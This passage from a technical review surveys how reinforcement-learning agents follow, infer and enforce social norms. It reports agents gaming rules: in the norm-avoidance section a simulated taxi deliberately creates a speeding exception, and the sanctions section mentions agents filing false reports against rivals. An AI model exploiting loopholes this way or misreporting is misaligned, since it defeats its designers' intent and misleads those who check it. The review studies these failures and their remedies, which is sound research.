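The weighted sum and the ranking produced identical results, so the table shows them together. Training with the norm removed five-sixths of the violations, and adding the filter removed nearly all the rest. On its own, the filter stopped the violations but ruined the agent's play, because the agent had learned a strategy that relied on eating ghosts, which it then could not carry out. Neufeld compares this agent to a car that drives up to private land and has to turn back, when it could have taken another route from the start.

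A filter that checks one action at a time can also let an agent reach a state where every option breaks a norm. In a larger maze with two ghosts, Pac-Man could get caught between them and escape only by eating one. The agent trained only on the task ate about 1,670 ghosts per 1,000 games. This fell to 43 with the filter alone, 34 with norm training alone and 21 with both. The gap between 43 and 34 is small, but it fits Neufeld's explanation that norm training teaches Pac-Man to avoid some of these situations.

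The ranking failed in the larger maze. There were too many states to store an estimate for each, so the agent estimated values from a few features, such as the number of ghosts nearby. Under the ranking, Pac-Man spent the whole game in its starting position, where it could not break the norm. Inaction is a natural result of putting compliance first when every useful action risks a violation.

The features also determined which norms the agent could follow. When Neufeld permitted it to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones, it still avoided both, because its features did not distinguish the colours. With a separate feature for each colour, it ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones per 1,000 games. A newcomer that has been given a rule therefore cannot follow it without being able to detect the difference the rule depends on.

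Alcaraz relaxes the ranking with a tolerance margin. Suppose one action has no expected violations and a reward of 10, a second has 0.2 expected violations and a reward of 15, and a third has 1 expected violation and a reward of 20. A strict ranking selects the first action. With a margin of 0.3, the agent treats the first two as equally compliant and selects the second for its higher reward. The margin also helps when learned estimates differ only by noise, since a strict ranking would reject a good action over a difference of 0.001. But the designer again has to choose a number, which determines how much violation the agent will accept for a higher reward.

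### Planning around prohibitions and obligations

Neufeld's agent needed thousands of games to learn a norm's consequences. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan instead give their orchard agents a model of how the environment works, so the agents can plan with a norm as soon as they believe in it. Their planner treats prohibitions and obligations differently. An agent can check a prohibition such as "don't take apples on someone else's land" at every step. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30% polluted, an agent in the cleaner's role has to clean it within 20 steps.

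The agent normally plans in a *reward-oriented mode*, in which it looks for apples and subtracts 1 for each prohibition it would break. This penalty cancels the value of an apple, so a forbidden apple is no more attractive than an empty cell. In this mode the agent ignores obligations that might arise later. This keeps planning simple, but a cleaner may wander to the far end of the orchard just before the river needs cleaning.

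When an obligation's trigger occurs, the agent switches to an *obligation-oriented mode*, in which apples no longer earn reward. The agent receives 1 for achieving the obligation's goal, still loses reward for its actions and for breaking prohibitions, and looks for the route to the goal that minimises these losses. With discounting, a goal ten steps away is worth only about 0.35 at the start, while crossing a forbidden cell right in front of the agent carries a penalty of 1, so the agent will usually go round. The planner therefore ranks obligations above the agent's own interests but treats prohibitions as penalties.

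If several obligations arise, the agent handles them in the order they were triggered, regardless of deadline. An urgent obligation can therefore lapse while the agent works on an older one that could have waited. Handling the obligation with the nearest deadline first would be a simple improvement, although the agent would still miss some obligations if it didn't have time for all of them.

### Acting on a norm that may not exist

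The planner described so far assumes that the agent knows which norms are in force. An uncertain agent should in principle weigh every possible set of norms by its probability, but 68 candidate norms produce about 3 × 10²⁰ sets. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use two shortcuts. With *thresholding*, the agent fully complies with any norm whose probability is at least 0.95 and ignores the others. With *sampling*, it draws a set of norms at random according to their probabilities, complies with that set for 10 or 15 steps, then draws again.

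Thresholding and sampling can both lead the robot with the forbidden cell to choose the worse action. Suppose it believes with probability 0.7 that the norm holds. Going round lowers its utility by 3 and crossing lowers it by 3.5 on average, so it should go round. Under thresholding it crosses, because 0.7 is below the threshold of 0.95. Under sampling it goes round in 70% of draws and crosses in the rest, for an average loss of 3.15. If the probability is 0.5, crossing lowers its utility by only 2.5 on average, so it should cross. It does so under thresholding, but under sampling it goes round half the time, for an average loss of 2.75.

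Thresholding makes behaviour steady and predictable, but a fixed threshold doesn't reflect how serious a violation would be. With a threshold of 0.95, an agent that is 90% sure of a norm ignores it whether the norm concerns a snack queue or someone's safety. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest thresholding for norms that have serious consequences when broken. This makes sense only if the designer lowers the threshold as the possible harm rises. In the robot's case, the right threshold is 0.6, the utility lost by taking the detour divided by the penalty.

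An agent that samples norms tries out some that it doubts, which can help a group without norms settle on some. But the agent also follows many rules that don't exist. Each of the 68 candidate norms starts with a probability of 0.05, so a new agent obeys three or four of them on average. The candidates include rules such as not moving while facing north.

Sampling also interrupts long tasks. Suppose an agent is 70% sure that it has a duty to clean the river, and it starts a job that takes more than 10 steps. The next draw has a 30% chance of leaving the duty out of the sample, in which case the agent abandons the job and goes back to collecting apples. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think this may be one reason obligations died out when their agents had to pass norms on to new members. Keeping an obligation in the sample until the agent has fulfilled it would probably avoid the problem.

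### When norms conflict with each other

An agent may be certain of every norm and still be unable to follow them all. In standard systems of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, two obligations that cannot both be met imply that everything is obligatory, which gives the agent no guidance. Maximizing the probability of full compliance does not help either, because that probability is zero for every policy.

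In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) avoid both problems by letting the agent suspend norms for a penalty. They give each norm a weight and write it in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. At every step the agent chooses an action and which norms to suspend. Suspending a norm for one step adds a penalty equal to its weight, and later penalties count for less. By minimising the total penalty, the agent suspends the least important norms for the shortest possible time.

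Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner with four norms:

- keep all rooms clean (weight 1);
- don't talk to people while they are speaking (weight 5);
- avoid damage to itself (weight 200);
- don't injure people or allow them to be injured (weight 40,000).

Suppose someone is talking while walking towards a room with a hazardous spill. Warning them breaks the norm against interrupting for one step, which carries a penalty of 5. Staying silent carries an expected penalty of 40,000 times the probability of an injury. The robot should therefore speak up if that probability is above 5/40,000, or 1 in 8,000. If the person is likely to finish the sentence before reaching the door, the robot can wait and break neither norm.

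Because the weights add up, many small violations can outweigh a serious one. Without discounting, 40,000 steps in a dirty room would count as much as one step with an injured person. Kasenberg and Scheutz also describe a stricter scheme in which higher-priority norms always come first and weights only settle conflicts between norms of equal priority. Under both schemes, a newcomer has to learn how much each norm matters as well as what it requires.

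The method also requires a lot of computation. To follow a norm that extends over time, the agent needs a record of its progress, and the planner has to consider every combination of these records with every state of the environment. Four norms with three stages each could multiply the number of states by 81. Scheutz and Little concede that this line of work was feasible only in small domains.

Some apparent conflicts are exceptions to a norm. Neufeld gives the case of a parent who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital. The theorem prover lets the duty to hurry override the speed limit, so the parent receives no punishment. That seems right when the emergency is nobody's fault, but less so when the agent's own choices created the conflict, because the agent then has no incentive to avoid such situations.

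Neufeld's method also has trouble with duties that apply only after another norm has been broken. Suppose an agent ought to keep silent but, if it makes a sound, ought to whisper. Whispering and shouting both break the rule of silence, and the non-compliance function gives both −1, so an agent that is going to make a sound has no reason to whisper. With weighted norms, whispering gets a smaller penalty because it breaks one rule, while shouting breaks two.

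### Norm avoidance

Exceptions create another problem, which Alcaraz calls *norm avoidance*. An agent avoids a norm when it exploits a loophole, for instance by bringing about an exception on purpose. Alcaraz mentions people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns because dog owners were allowed outside. This followed the rule but defeated its purpose. In a version of Pac-Man where the player may eat an orange ghost in self-defence if it is close, a player that earns points for eating ghosts has a reason to approach the orange ones.

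Alcaraz encountered the problem while testing π-NoCCHIO, a system that uses models of several interested parties to decide whether a norm applies. For an autonomous taxi, the parties were the taxi company and the police. For example, the company's model exempts taxis from the rule against stopping on the road, but the police model cancels the exemption if there is a parking space nearby. The system records a violation when the taxi breaks a norm that still applies after both models are taken into account. The taxi prioritises avoiding violations over reward.

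One of the rules allowed a taxi to speed if it was running late, and the system treated the taxi as late whenever it had a passenger in the evening. In one version of the task, the taxi lost no reward by waiting before it picked up its passenger, so it learned to wait until evening and then speed. This earned it the highest reward possible without a violation. A heavier penalty or a stricter ranking would not have changed the behaviour, because it complied with the norms as written and the system did not count it as a violation.

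Alcaraz's remedy is to make the agent track whether it was responsible for the exception. The agent learns to predict how likely each action is to lift a norm. It counts as responsible if it lifted the norm when another available action would have made this less likely. Alcaraz then adds this information to the ranking in three ways:

- *Lex* minimises violations, then failures to comply with norms that the agent itself lifted, and then maximises reward.
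- *Lex-C* also tries to reach the agent's goals and, among the ways of doing so, prefers those that comply with norms even if someone else has lifted them.
- *Lex-O* works like Lex-C but lets the agent benefit from an exception that it brought about while pursuing another legitimate goal.

Alcaraz tested the three remedies, Lex, Lex-C and Lex-O, on six small decision problems. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one. Lex was right in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. In one problem, a tram may exceed the speed limit if it is behind schedule. The reward-maximising tram waits at a stop to pick up more passengers, falls behind and then speeds. All three remedies make it leave on time. In another problem, an obstacle blocks the road, which lifts the ban on driving on the pavement, but a longer route is open. Lex uses the pavement because the car did not cause the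 obstruction, while Lex-C and Lex-O take the longer route.

Lex-C and Lex-O give different results when a household gives some of its energy to its neighbours and is left short. Households that are short may buy extra energy from the national grid. Lex-O allows this household to buy because sharing was a goal in its own right, but Lex-C does not. Alcaraz considers buying correct but accepts that others may disagree, in which case Lex-C would have the perfect score. The same action can be generous or calculating depending on why the agent took it. Lex-O distinguishes the two by checking the goals that the designer has listed, so an agent could still use a listed goal to hide a calculating motive.

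The result of six out of six is weaker evidence than it seems, because Alcaraz built the problems from the same distinctions that define norm avoidance, and every action in them has only one possible outcome. Lex-C and Lex-O also require the designer to mark which states count as goals. None of the remedies covers agents that work together by each creating the exception that frees another from a norm. Alcaraz leaves this problem open, and it matters most in the groups that norm-learning agents are meant to join.

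## Inferring norms from what other agents do and avoid

An agent can only plan around norms that it knows or suspects. A newcomer that hasn't been told the norms can learn about them by watching other agents. The actions they avoid can be as informative as the ones they take, particularly when they pass up something they want.

### Why a forgone gain is evidence

An agent that walks past a ripe apple may be obeying a rule or just heading somewhere else. The less likely it was to leave the apple if no rule existed, the stronger the evidence for a rule. If the apple is one step away and no others are in sight, an agent free to take it almost certainly would, so leaving it suggests a rule. If the agent was on its way to a larger patch, leaving the apple is very weak evidence of one.

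This reasoning works only if the observer knows what the others want. An observer that didn't know agents value apples could not tell restraint from indifference. The reasoning also cannot reveal a ban on something nobody wants to do. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) simulated agents crossing a grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. Their algorithm did not find a constraint against moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the goal would rarely make that move anyway.

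### Bayesian rule induction

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan turn this reasoning into a learning method called Bayesian rule induction. The learner starts with a list of possible rules and updates the probability of each one as it watches the other agents act.

The rules have a logical form. A prohibition consists of a type of action and a result that the action must not have. For example, "don't take apples from other agents' land" forbids moving to a cell that holds an apple and belongs to someone else. An obligation consists of a trigger, a goal and a deadline, as in the planner. To build the list of rules, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan combined features of the orchard, such as who owns a cell, how many apples surround it and how dirty the river is, with numerical thresholds. This produced 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations, including a duty to sanction anyone who breaks a norm.

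The learner then has to estimate how likely an action is if a given rule holds. It uses the same planner that it uses for its own decisions. The planner calculates Q, the total reward another agent can expect from each available action, with the penalty for breaking the rule already subtracted. The learner assumes that agents usually choose actions with a high Q, but not always:

P(action a | norm v) ∝ exp(Q_v(a))

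The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The learner scales the results so that the probabilities of all available actions add up to 1. An action whose Q is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

Finally, the learner updates its belief with Bayes' rule:

new P(v) ∝ P(observed actions | v) · old P(v)

To see how this works, suppose that an agent leaves a certain kind of apple with probability 0.9 if a norm forbids taking it and 0.2 if no norm does. These two figures are invented, but the starting belief of 0.05 is the one Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan used. After one refusal, the weight on the norm is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 and the weight on there being no norm is 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. The new belief is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.19), or about 0.19. Further observations change it as follows:

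| Observation | Belief in the norm |
|---|---|
| None yet | 0.05 |
| First refusal | 0.19 |
| Second refusal | 0.52 |
| Third refusal | 0.83 |
| Fourth refusal | 0.96 |
| An agent takes such an apple | 0.73 |

After four refusals, the learner's belief in the norm passes 0.95, the threshold at which the orchard agents start to comply. A single violation then lowers it to 0.73, because taking the apple is eight times as likely without the norm (0.8) as with it (0.1). The learner must see two more refusals before its belief passes the threshold again.

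In the orchard model itself, each observation probably counts for less. If an agent can only take an apple worth 1 or leave it, and later rewards are ignored, the formula gives a probability of 0.27 that the agent leaves the apple when there is no norm. With a norm, the violation penalty of 1 cancels the apple's value, so the learner expects the agent to leave it only half the time. With these numbers, the learner needs ten refusals before its belief in the norm passes 0.95, and a violation then lowers that belief by less than 0.02. A learner that expects frequent violations is therefore slow both to adopt a norm and to give it up.

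### Assuming that the norms are shared

The learner assumes that the same norms apply to everyone, so it can combine evidence from the whole group. Under the invented figures, if it sees four agents each leave one apple, it holds a belief of 0.96, the same as if it had watched one agent leave four. A learner that treated each agent's rules as private would hold four separate beliefs of 0.19 and would have no reason to think that any of these rules applied to itself.

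The learner also assumes that the others already know the norms for certain. This means it doesn't have to work out what each agent believes, but the assumption is wrong whenever the others are still learning too. *Reading the Room* (2026) instead prompts a language model, as a newcomer, to infer what each agent believes a hidden norm of conversation to be, one agent at a time. The newcomer also rates how strongly each agent is teaching the norm and how strongly it is enforcing it. This should help in a group where only some members know the norm, although the newcomer has to make many more judgements and could get any of them wrong.

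Pooling evidence from a divided group can mislead a learner. With the invented figures, one refusal and one violation together lower the odds of a norm by almost half. If half the group follows a rule and half doesn't, the learner would therefore conclude that no rule exists, even if those who follow it take it very seriously.

### Treating each norm separately

An exact learner would have to track far too many sets of norms, so Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan update each norm as if it were the only one that might be in force, a shortcut called a mean-field approximation.

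Judging each rule separately has a drawback, because two rules that explain the same behaviour both get full credit for it. Suppose the rules "don't take apples from other agents' land" and "don't enter other agents' land" each have a prior probability of 0.05, and each predicts refusals with probability 0.9. After four refusals, a learner that treats the rules separately gives each a probability of 0.96. A learner that considers them together gives a probability of 0.98 that at least one holds, but only about 0.5 to each. Once one rule accounts for the behaviour, there is less reason to believe the other, which statisticians call explaining away.

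Even with exact inference, a learner would need a better way of acting on its beliefs, such as avoiding whatever most of the plausible rule sets forbid. With a threshold of 0.95, the exact learner in this example would obey neither rule, despite being almost certain that one of them was real.

In *Language and Experience* (2025), an agent learns how a game works by keeping 20 complete sets of rules. It repeatedly copies the sets that best explain what it has seen and makes small changes to them, guided by events in the game and by advice such as "yellow kills you". These rules describe what happens in a game, not what a group permits, but a norm learner could use the same method to compare overlapping rules.

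### What the orchard learner got right and wrong

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the method by placing one learner among three experienced agents: a cleaner, a farmer and an "egalitarian". The experienced agents followed five norms (two prohibitions and three obligations). For example, agents could not take apples from other agents' land, cleaners had to clean the river and farmers had to pay cleaners. Each episode lasted 300 steps, with 13 runs for each condition.

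By the end, the learner had adopted 83% of the real norms (its recall), but only 32% of the rules it had adopted were real (its precision). The last two columns of this table are rough estimates calculated from those averages.

| Steps | Recall | Precision | Real norms adopted | False norms adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
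| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 4.2 | 8.8 |

In the last 75 steps the learner learned about one more false rule and hardly any real ones. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, precision fell to 0.06, which again means about nine false rules. The learner seems to learn a similar number of false rules however many norms the group has.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast the 300 steps their learner took with the millions that trial-and-error methods need. But their learner started with a model of the environment, knowledge of what the other agents wanted and a list of candidate norms that included the correct ones, so the comparison mainly shows how much such knowledge speeds up learning.

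The learner failed to infer the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, giving it an average probability of only 0.4 after 300 steps. To pay, the farmer had to chase the cleaner and hand over apples, which was hard to do in time. The learner often treated missed payments as evidence that the duty didn't exist. A better learner might count the chase as evidence for the duty, since a farmer with no duty to pay would have no reason to follow the cleaner.

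The learner also mistook accidental regularities for prohibitions. For example, it inferred that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% polluted. The other agents cleaned the river regularly, so it did not get that dirty, and the learner attributed this to a rule. The mistake is harmless while the river stays clean, but if pollution passed 55%, the learner would have a reason to stand still when the river most needed cleaning.

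Many other false rules overlapped with real ones. An agent that cleans the river whenever pollution exceeds 30% also complies with a rule to clean it above 40%, and the learner adopted both rules because it assessed each one separately. An agent that already follows the real norm behaves no differently if it also adopts a weaker version, so low precision partly overstates the problem. In *NormGym*, language-model agents had almost the opposite weakness, as they learned little about the norm from watching others comply.

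### Effects on the harvest and the orchard

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also compared groups whose experienced agents followed all five norms with groups whose experienced agents followed none. With the norms, the group's total reward kept rising throughout the episode and few apple fields became exhausted, whereas the number of exhausted fields rose quickly without them.

The duties to clean the river seem to have produced much of the effect. Prohibitions on picking apples from sparse patches made little difference, perhaps because the apples agents left behind offset the gain from faster regrowth.

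These 2024 results come from one small simulated orchard, with norms the researchers chose because they were likely to help. Three of the four agents knew the norms from the start. The experiment therefore shows that useful norms benefit a group that already follows them, but it shows less about how much the newcomer's learning contributed.

### Earlier work on norm identification

Researchers in multi-agent systems had been working on the same problem for years under the name norm identification. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2013) describes an observer that uses sanctions to identify what is prohibited. The observer watches a simulated park and records recent events. Suppose agent A eats, drops litter and walks on, and agent B then yells at A. The observer recognises yelling as a sanction but doesn't know what A did wrong. It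 collects the events that came before each sanction and uses data mining to find recurring sequences.

Harmless events such as walking can also come before many sanctions, so the observer asks nearby agents whether each candidate norm it finds is really a norm. It could ask for a list of norms at the start, but the list might be long and other agents might lie. Obligations are harder to identify this way because the sanction is for a failure to act, such as not leaving a tip.

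The observer also drops a norm if it stops seeing sanctions. Savarimuthu and colleagues recognise that this is risky, because sanctions also stop when everyone has accepted the norm. An agent that drops such a norm may break it, get punished and have to learn it again.

Oren and Meneguzzi (2013), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, rely on behaviour instead. Their observer works out what other agents are trying to do, then looks for states the agents always reach or always avoid on the way. The simplest version assumes that no agent breaks a norm.

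*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) combines both kinds of evidence. Agents travel through a network of 35 points, and norms require or forbid visiting particular points. For each candidate norm, the observer calculates the odds that it exists versus there being no norms.

In the simulation, agents notice 99% of violations and punish 99% of those they notice. At each step, there is also a 1% chance of punishment for an unrelated reason. If a traveller takes a step that a candidate norm forbids and is punished, the odds of that norm rise by a factor of 98. If the step goes unpunished, the odds fall by a factor of 50. When enforcement is less reliable, the absence of punishment becomes much weaker evidence than punishment. If only a quarter of violations led to punishment, a punished step would still multiply the odds by 26, while an unpunished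 one would reduce them by only a quarter.

Travellers' route choices provide weaker evidence. Suppose four equally good routes lead to a destination and a candidate norm rules out one of them. Seeing a traveller use a permitted route multiplies the odds that the norm exists by only 1.3. If the norm rules out three of the four and the traveller takes the remaining one, the factor is about 4. As with the apples, the evidence is stronger when the traveller has given up more.

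Cranefield and colleagues judged the learner by its behaviour instead of its list of rules. In their test, precision is the percentage of the learner's planned routes that comply with the true norms. Recall is the percentage of truly permitted routes that the learner still considers permitted. After 20 observations, the three approaches compared as follows:

| Method | Precision, 1% violations | Recall, 1% violations | Precision, 30% violations | Recall, 30% violations |
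|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 65 | 96 | 67 | 85 |
| Data mining from sanctions | 45 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Plan recognition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The older methods prohibited too much, so they rejected nearly all the permitted routes. But the test favoured the Bayesian method, because the simulated travellers chose their routes exactly as the learner assumed. The norms also came from the Bayesian method's own rule language, as Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge. Even with these advantages, about a third of the routes the Bayesian method planned broke a norm.

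This method, like the orchard learner, needs a complete list of candidate norms in advance. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) replaces the list with a grammar that can generate an unlimited number of norms. The learner starts with a random norm, repeatedly replaces part of it, and tends to keep changes that explain the observations better. The grammar gives simpler norms a higher prior, so the learner needs more evidence to accept a complicated one.

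The test used a simulated robot arm that sorts blocks into three zones. The robot had to put a block in zone 2 if it had just put a red block in zone 1, but it could also put square blocks in zone 3. The search found this norm, or an equivalent one, when the robot ignored the norm in at most about a quarter of its runs. Above that rate, "no norm" was sometimes the better explanation. However, the learner knew the rate in advance, which a real newcomer would not. The separate searches also did not converge on the same distribution of norms, so the method is better at finding a good candidate than at estimating how certain the learner should be.

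Alcaraz, who reviewed 15 years of research on norm identification, calls it a challenge to detect prohibitions without seeing them enforced. Research on learning from demonstrations addresses a very similar problem.

### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches an agent and infers what reward it is pursuing. Scobee and Sastry instead assume that the observer already knows the reward and the environment, and ask which additional constraints would explain what the agent does.

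Their method compares the routes an unconstrained agent would probably take with those the demonstrators took. Suppose the unconstrained agent would take route A with probability 0.6, route B with 0.3 and route C with 0.1, but all five demonstrations use route B. Ruling out A raises the probability of B from 0.3 to 0.75 and makes the five demonstrations about 98 times as likely. Ruling out C makes them only 1.7 times as likely. The best single constraint is therefore the one that removes the most likely routes without removing any that the demonstrators used.

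Without a stopping rule, this method would forbid everything that nobody had demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one constraint at a time and stop when the next one would improve the fit too little. If the stopping threshold is very low and there are fewer than ten demonstrations, the inferred constraints fit the data well but many of them are false.

They also tried the method on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. They first estimated the reward from people crossing the empty floor, then used the paths people took around the obstacle to work out where it was. The algorithm correctly found an obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three places where there was nothing.

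A single violation in the demonstrations makes this method reject a constraint completely, whereas a Bayesian learner only becomes less confident in it. The original version is therefore a poor fit for real groups, where somebody usually breaks the rules. It is also exact only when actions have predictable results. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends it to uncertain outcomes and estimates how much risk the demonstrator accepts. Otherwise an observer might mistake caution near a cliff for a rule against going there.

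More recent methods replace the list of possible constraints with a trained classifier. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a process that alternates between two steps. One trains an agent to maximize reward under the current constraint. The other adjusts the constraint to separate the states this agent visits from those the expert visits. The process can find one constraint that fits several tasks, much as the orchard learner finds one norm that fits several agents.

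Most constraint-inference methods assume that all the demonstrators want the same thing, which is rarely true of a group. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, learning the experts' shared constraints and each expert's own preferences at the same time. Their method comes closest to Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's picture of agents that follow common rules while pursuing different interests. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) applies constraint inference to robots that must infer a partner's constraints to work with it without prior practice.

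But a constraint is not necessarily a norm. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because its engine is too weak. Both constraints appear in the data only as things the car never does. A newcomer with a more powerful engine could accelerate harder, but the speed limit would still apply to it. To learn the difference by watching, the newcomer would have to see a car break the limit and see how others reacted.

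## Learning norms from public sanctions

If other drivers honk at a car that exceeds 100 km/h but ignore one that accelerates unusually hard, a newcomer can conclude that only the speed limit is a norm. Learning from sanctions also takes less background knowledge than learning from conduct, because the observer has to recognise a punishment and look at what happened just before it, but doesn't need to know what the others want.

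### What a punishment reveals

People treat punishment as a message as well as an incentive. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one, provided it communicates something. If punishment worked only by making an act less rewarding, a harmless punishment should have no effect.

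What people learn from a punishment depends on what they think of the punisher. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, told 358 participants about invented societies with unfamiliar customs. In one, an authority caught someone "daxing" and could take away all, half or none of that person's "jats". On average, participants thought an act was more wrong if the authority had punished it. This effect was about twice as large when they had been told that the authority cared about justice but had been told nothing about the act. It was nearly halved when they had been told that the authority did not particularly care about justice. Participants who already believed the act was not wrong tended to conclude that the authority was biased against the offender.

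Radkani and colleagues explain these results with a model in which the observer reasons backwards from the punishment. The observer assumes that a punisher weighs its own gains and losses, the harm to the target, and how well the punishment fits the offence. A harsh punishment could therefore point to a serious offence or a hostile punisher, so the observer revises its beliefs about the offence and the punisher at the same time.

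Agents in an orchard have a selfish motive for punishing, because a zapped rival cannot move and so cannot eat. A learner can therefore infer little about the group's norms from one zap beside an apple tree. It can infer more from many zaps, because agents competing for food attack near it whatever the target has done, while agents enforcing a norm also attack offenders where there is no food. Comparing many cases doesn't help if nearly everyone punishes for the same selfish reason, and it can mislead the learner if agents lie, as when those studied by Ye and Steinhardt filed false reports against competitors.

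### A game in which everyone sees the sanctions

Many methods for getting learning agents to cooperate require them to see one another's rewards, which is often impractical. A company may want to keep its agent's reward function secret, or may have built it from private user data, and people cannot broadcast their rewards at all. Sanctions such as a honk or a one-star review are already public, so Vinitsky and colleagues asked whether agents could learn to cooperate if sanctions were the only thing they shared.

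Their *Markov game with public sanctions* adds two things to an ordinary Markov game:

- a set of sanctioning opportunities, which are pairs (i, j) such that agent i could sanction agent j at that moment;
- a public record of what happened at each opportunity, which every agent receives one step later.

Each entry in the record has the form (i, j, c, z), where the context c is what agent i had observed before deciding whether to punish agent j, and the outcome z is 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. Vinitsky and colleagues compare the record to gossip, or to a database that all self-driving cars can read and add to.

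The context has to contain enough information to judge the other agent. In principle it could include everything agent i has ever seen, but Vinitsky and colleagues use a single image, which is enough because agents in their games change colour according to what they have recently done. They compare this to an adult who sees a child with chocolate all over its face and can scold it for stealing a cookie without having seen the theft.

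The record counts every unused opportunity to punish as approval, even when an agent ignores an offender because it is busy eating. The researchers left out moments when an agent's beam was recharging, but they could not remove every case where an agent held back for some reason other than approval. The approvals are therefore less reliable evidence than the punishments.

### The Classifier Norm Model

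The agent that Vinitsky and colleagues designed for this game, the Classifier Norm Model, has two parts. The first is a classifier Ψ, a neural network that looks at a context and estimates the probability that the group would punish. Each agent has its own classifier and trains it on the public record by minimising the cross-entropy loss

L = −(1/M) · Σ [ z · log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) · log(1 − Ψ(c)) ]

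where M is the number of sanctioning opportunities. Only one of the two terms counts for each opportunity, depending on whether z is 1 or 0. If the classifier predicts a punishment with probability 0.9 and the punishment happens, the loss is only 0.1. If it doesn't happen, the loss is 2.3. Confident mistakes therefore cost the classifier far more than cautious ones.

The record shows each encounter from the viewpoint of the agent that could have punished, so an agent can apply what it has learned from other agents' encounters directly to what it sees.

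Predicting the group's reaction gives the agent no reason to join in. The second part of the model provides one, in the form of an extra reward:

- +α if the agent punishes when Ψ is at least 0.5;
- −β if it punishes when Ψ is below 0.5;
- 0 if it doesn't punish.

The agent then learns by trial and error to maximise its reward from the game plus this extra reward. Its policy also receives the classifier's yes-or-no prediction as an input.

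The extra reward depends only on how the agent punishes others. The agent loses nothing for breaking the norm, so it complies only to avoid punishment. This is almost the reverse of the norm-augmented Markov game, where a built-in penalty for violations makes agents comply even if nobody punishes them. In a group that never punished, an agent using the Classifier Norm Model could break the norm without penalty.

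### How a chance pattern becomes a norm

At first the agents act almost at random, and any differences in whom they punish are small. Two details of the model let these differences grow.

Punishments are rare, so a classifier trained on every event could do well by always predicting no punishment. To avoid this, Vinitsky and colleagues draw 32 punished cases and 1,024 unpunished ones for each update, and average the loss over each set separately so that the two sets count equally. With this loss, the best prediction for a context is above 0.5 whenever the group punishes it more often than average, even if punishment there is still rare.

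Suppose half of all opportunities involve grey agents, which have not been working, and half involve red ones, which have. The group zaps grey agents at 1.5% of opportunities and red agents at 0.5%. With the ordinary average, the classifier would learn to predict 0.015 for grey agents and 0.005 for red ones, and every zap would bring a penalty. If opportunities with a zap and those without one get equal total weight, it learns to predict about 0.60 and 0.33 instead.

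The extra reward also depends on a threshold of 0.5. The prediction of 0.60 is above it, so punishing a grey agent now earns the full reward α, just as it would if the prediction were 0.99. Punishing a red agent incurs the full penalty β. Agents therefore start to punish grey agents more and red agents less, which makes the pattern in the record clearer. Because grey agents are punished more often, more agents also start working.

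The same process can determine which kind of work the group does. If the group happens to punish agents that plant green berries slightly more than agents that plant red ones, the gap can widen until hardly any agents plant green. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. The effect doesn't depend on whether the norm is good, because the classifier learns only what the group punishes.

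### The berry field and the river

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the model in two games that combine free riding with a start-up problem. In the first, *Allelopathic Harvest*, 16 agents share a field with 384 places where red, green or blue berries can grow. Agents can replant a berry in another colour. Each colour grows faster when there is more of it, so the group does best by planting only one colour.

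Half of the agents get a reward of 2 for a red berry and 1 for any other. The other half have the same preference for green, and nobody prefers blue. The following estimates come from the game's growth rates and assume that agents eat berries as soon as they appear. The estimates for single-colour fields also assume that all agents eat the same number of berries.

| Field | Berries per step, whole group | Reward per step, whole group |
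|---|---|---|
| One third of each colour | 0.12 | at most 0.20 |
| All blue | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All red or all green | 0.37 | 0.55 |

A field of one colour produces three times as many berries as an evenly mixed one. But planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, and the two halves of the group disagree about which colour to choose.

The second game, *Clean Up with Startup Problem*, is the version of Clean Up in which the agents have to concentrate on one of two kinds of pollution. Each apple is worth 1.

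In both games, an agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted or the pollution it last cleaned. Agents that eat without working turn grey, although in Clean Up they can eat 20 apples first. Any agent can zap another at short range. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second zap within 50 steps removes the target for 25 steps and subtracts 10 from its reward. In a field of only red or only green berries, an average agent would need roughly 300 steps to regain that reward.

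### What the groups achieved

The comparison groups used the same learning algorithm without any influence from the classifier. Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times and Clean Up 10 times.

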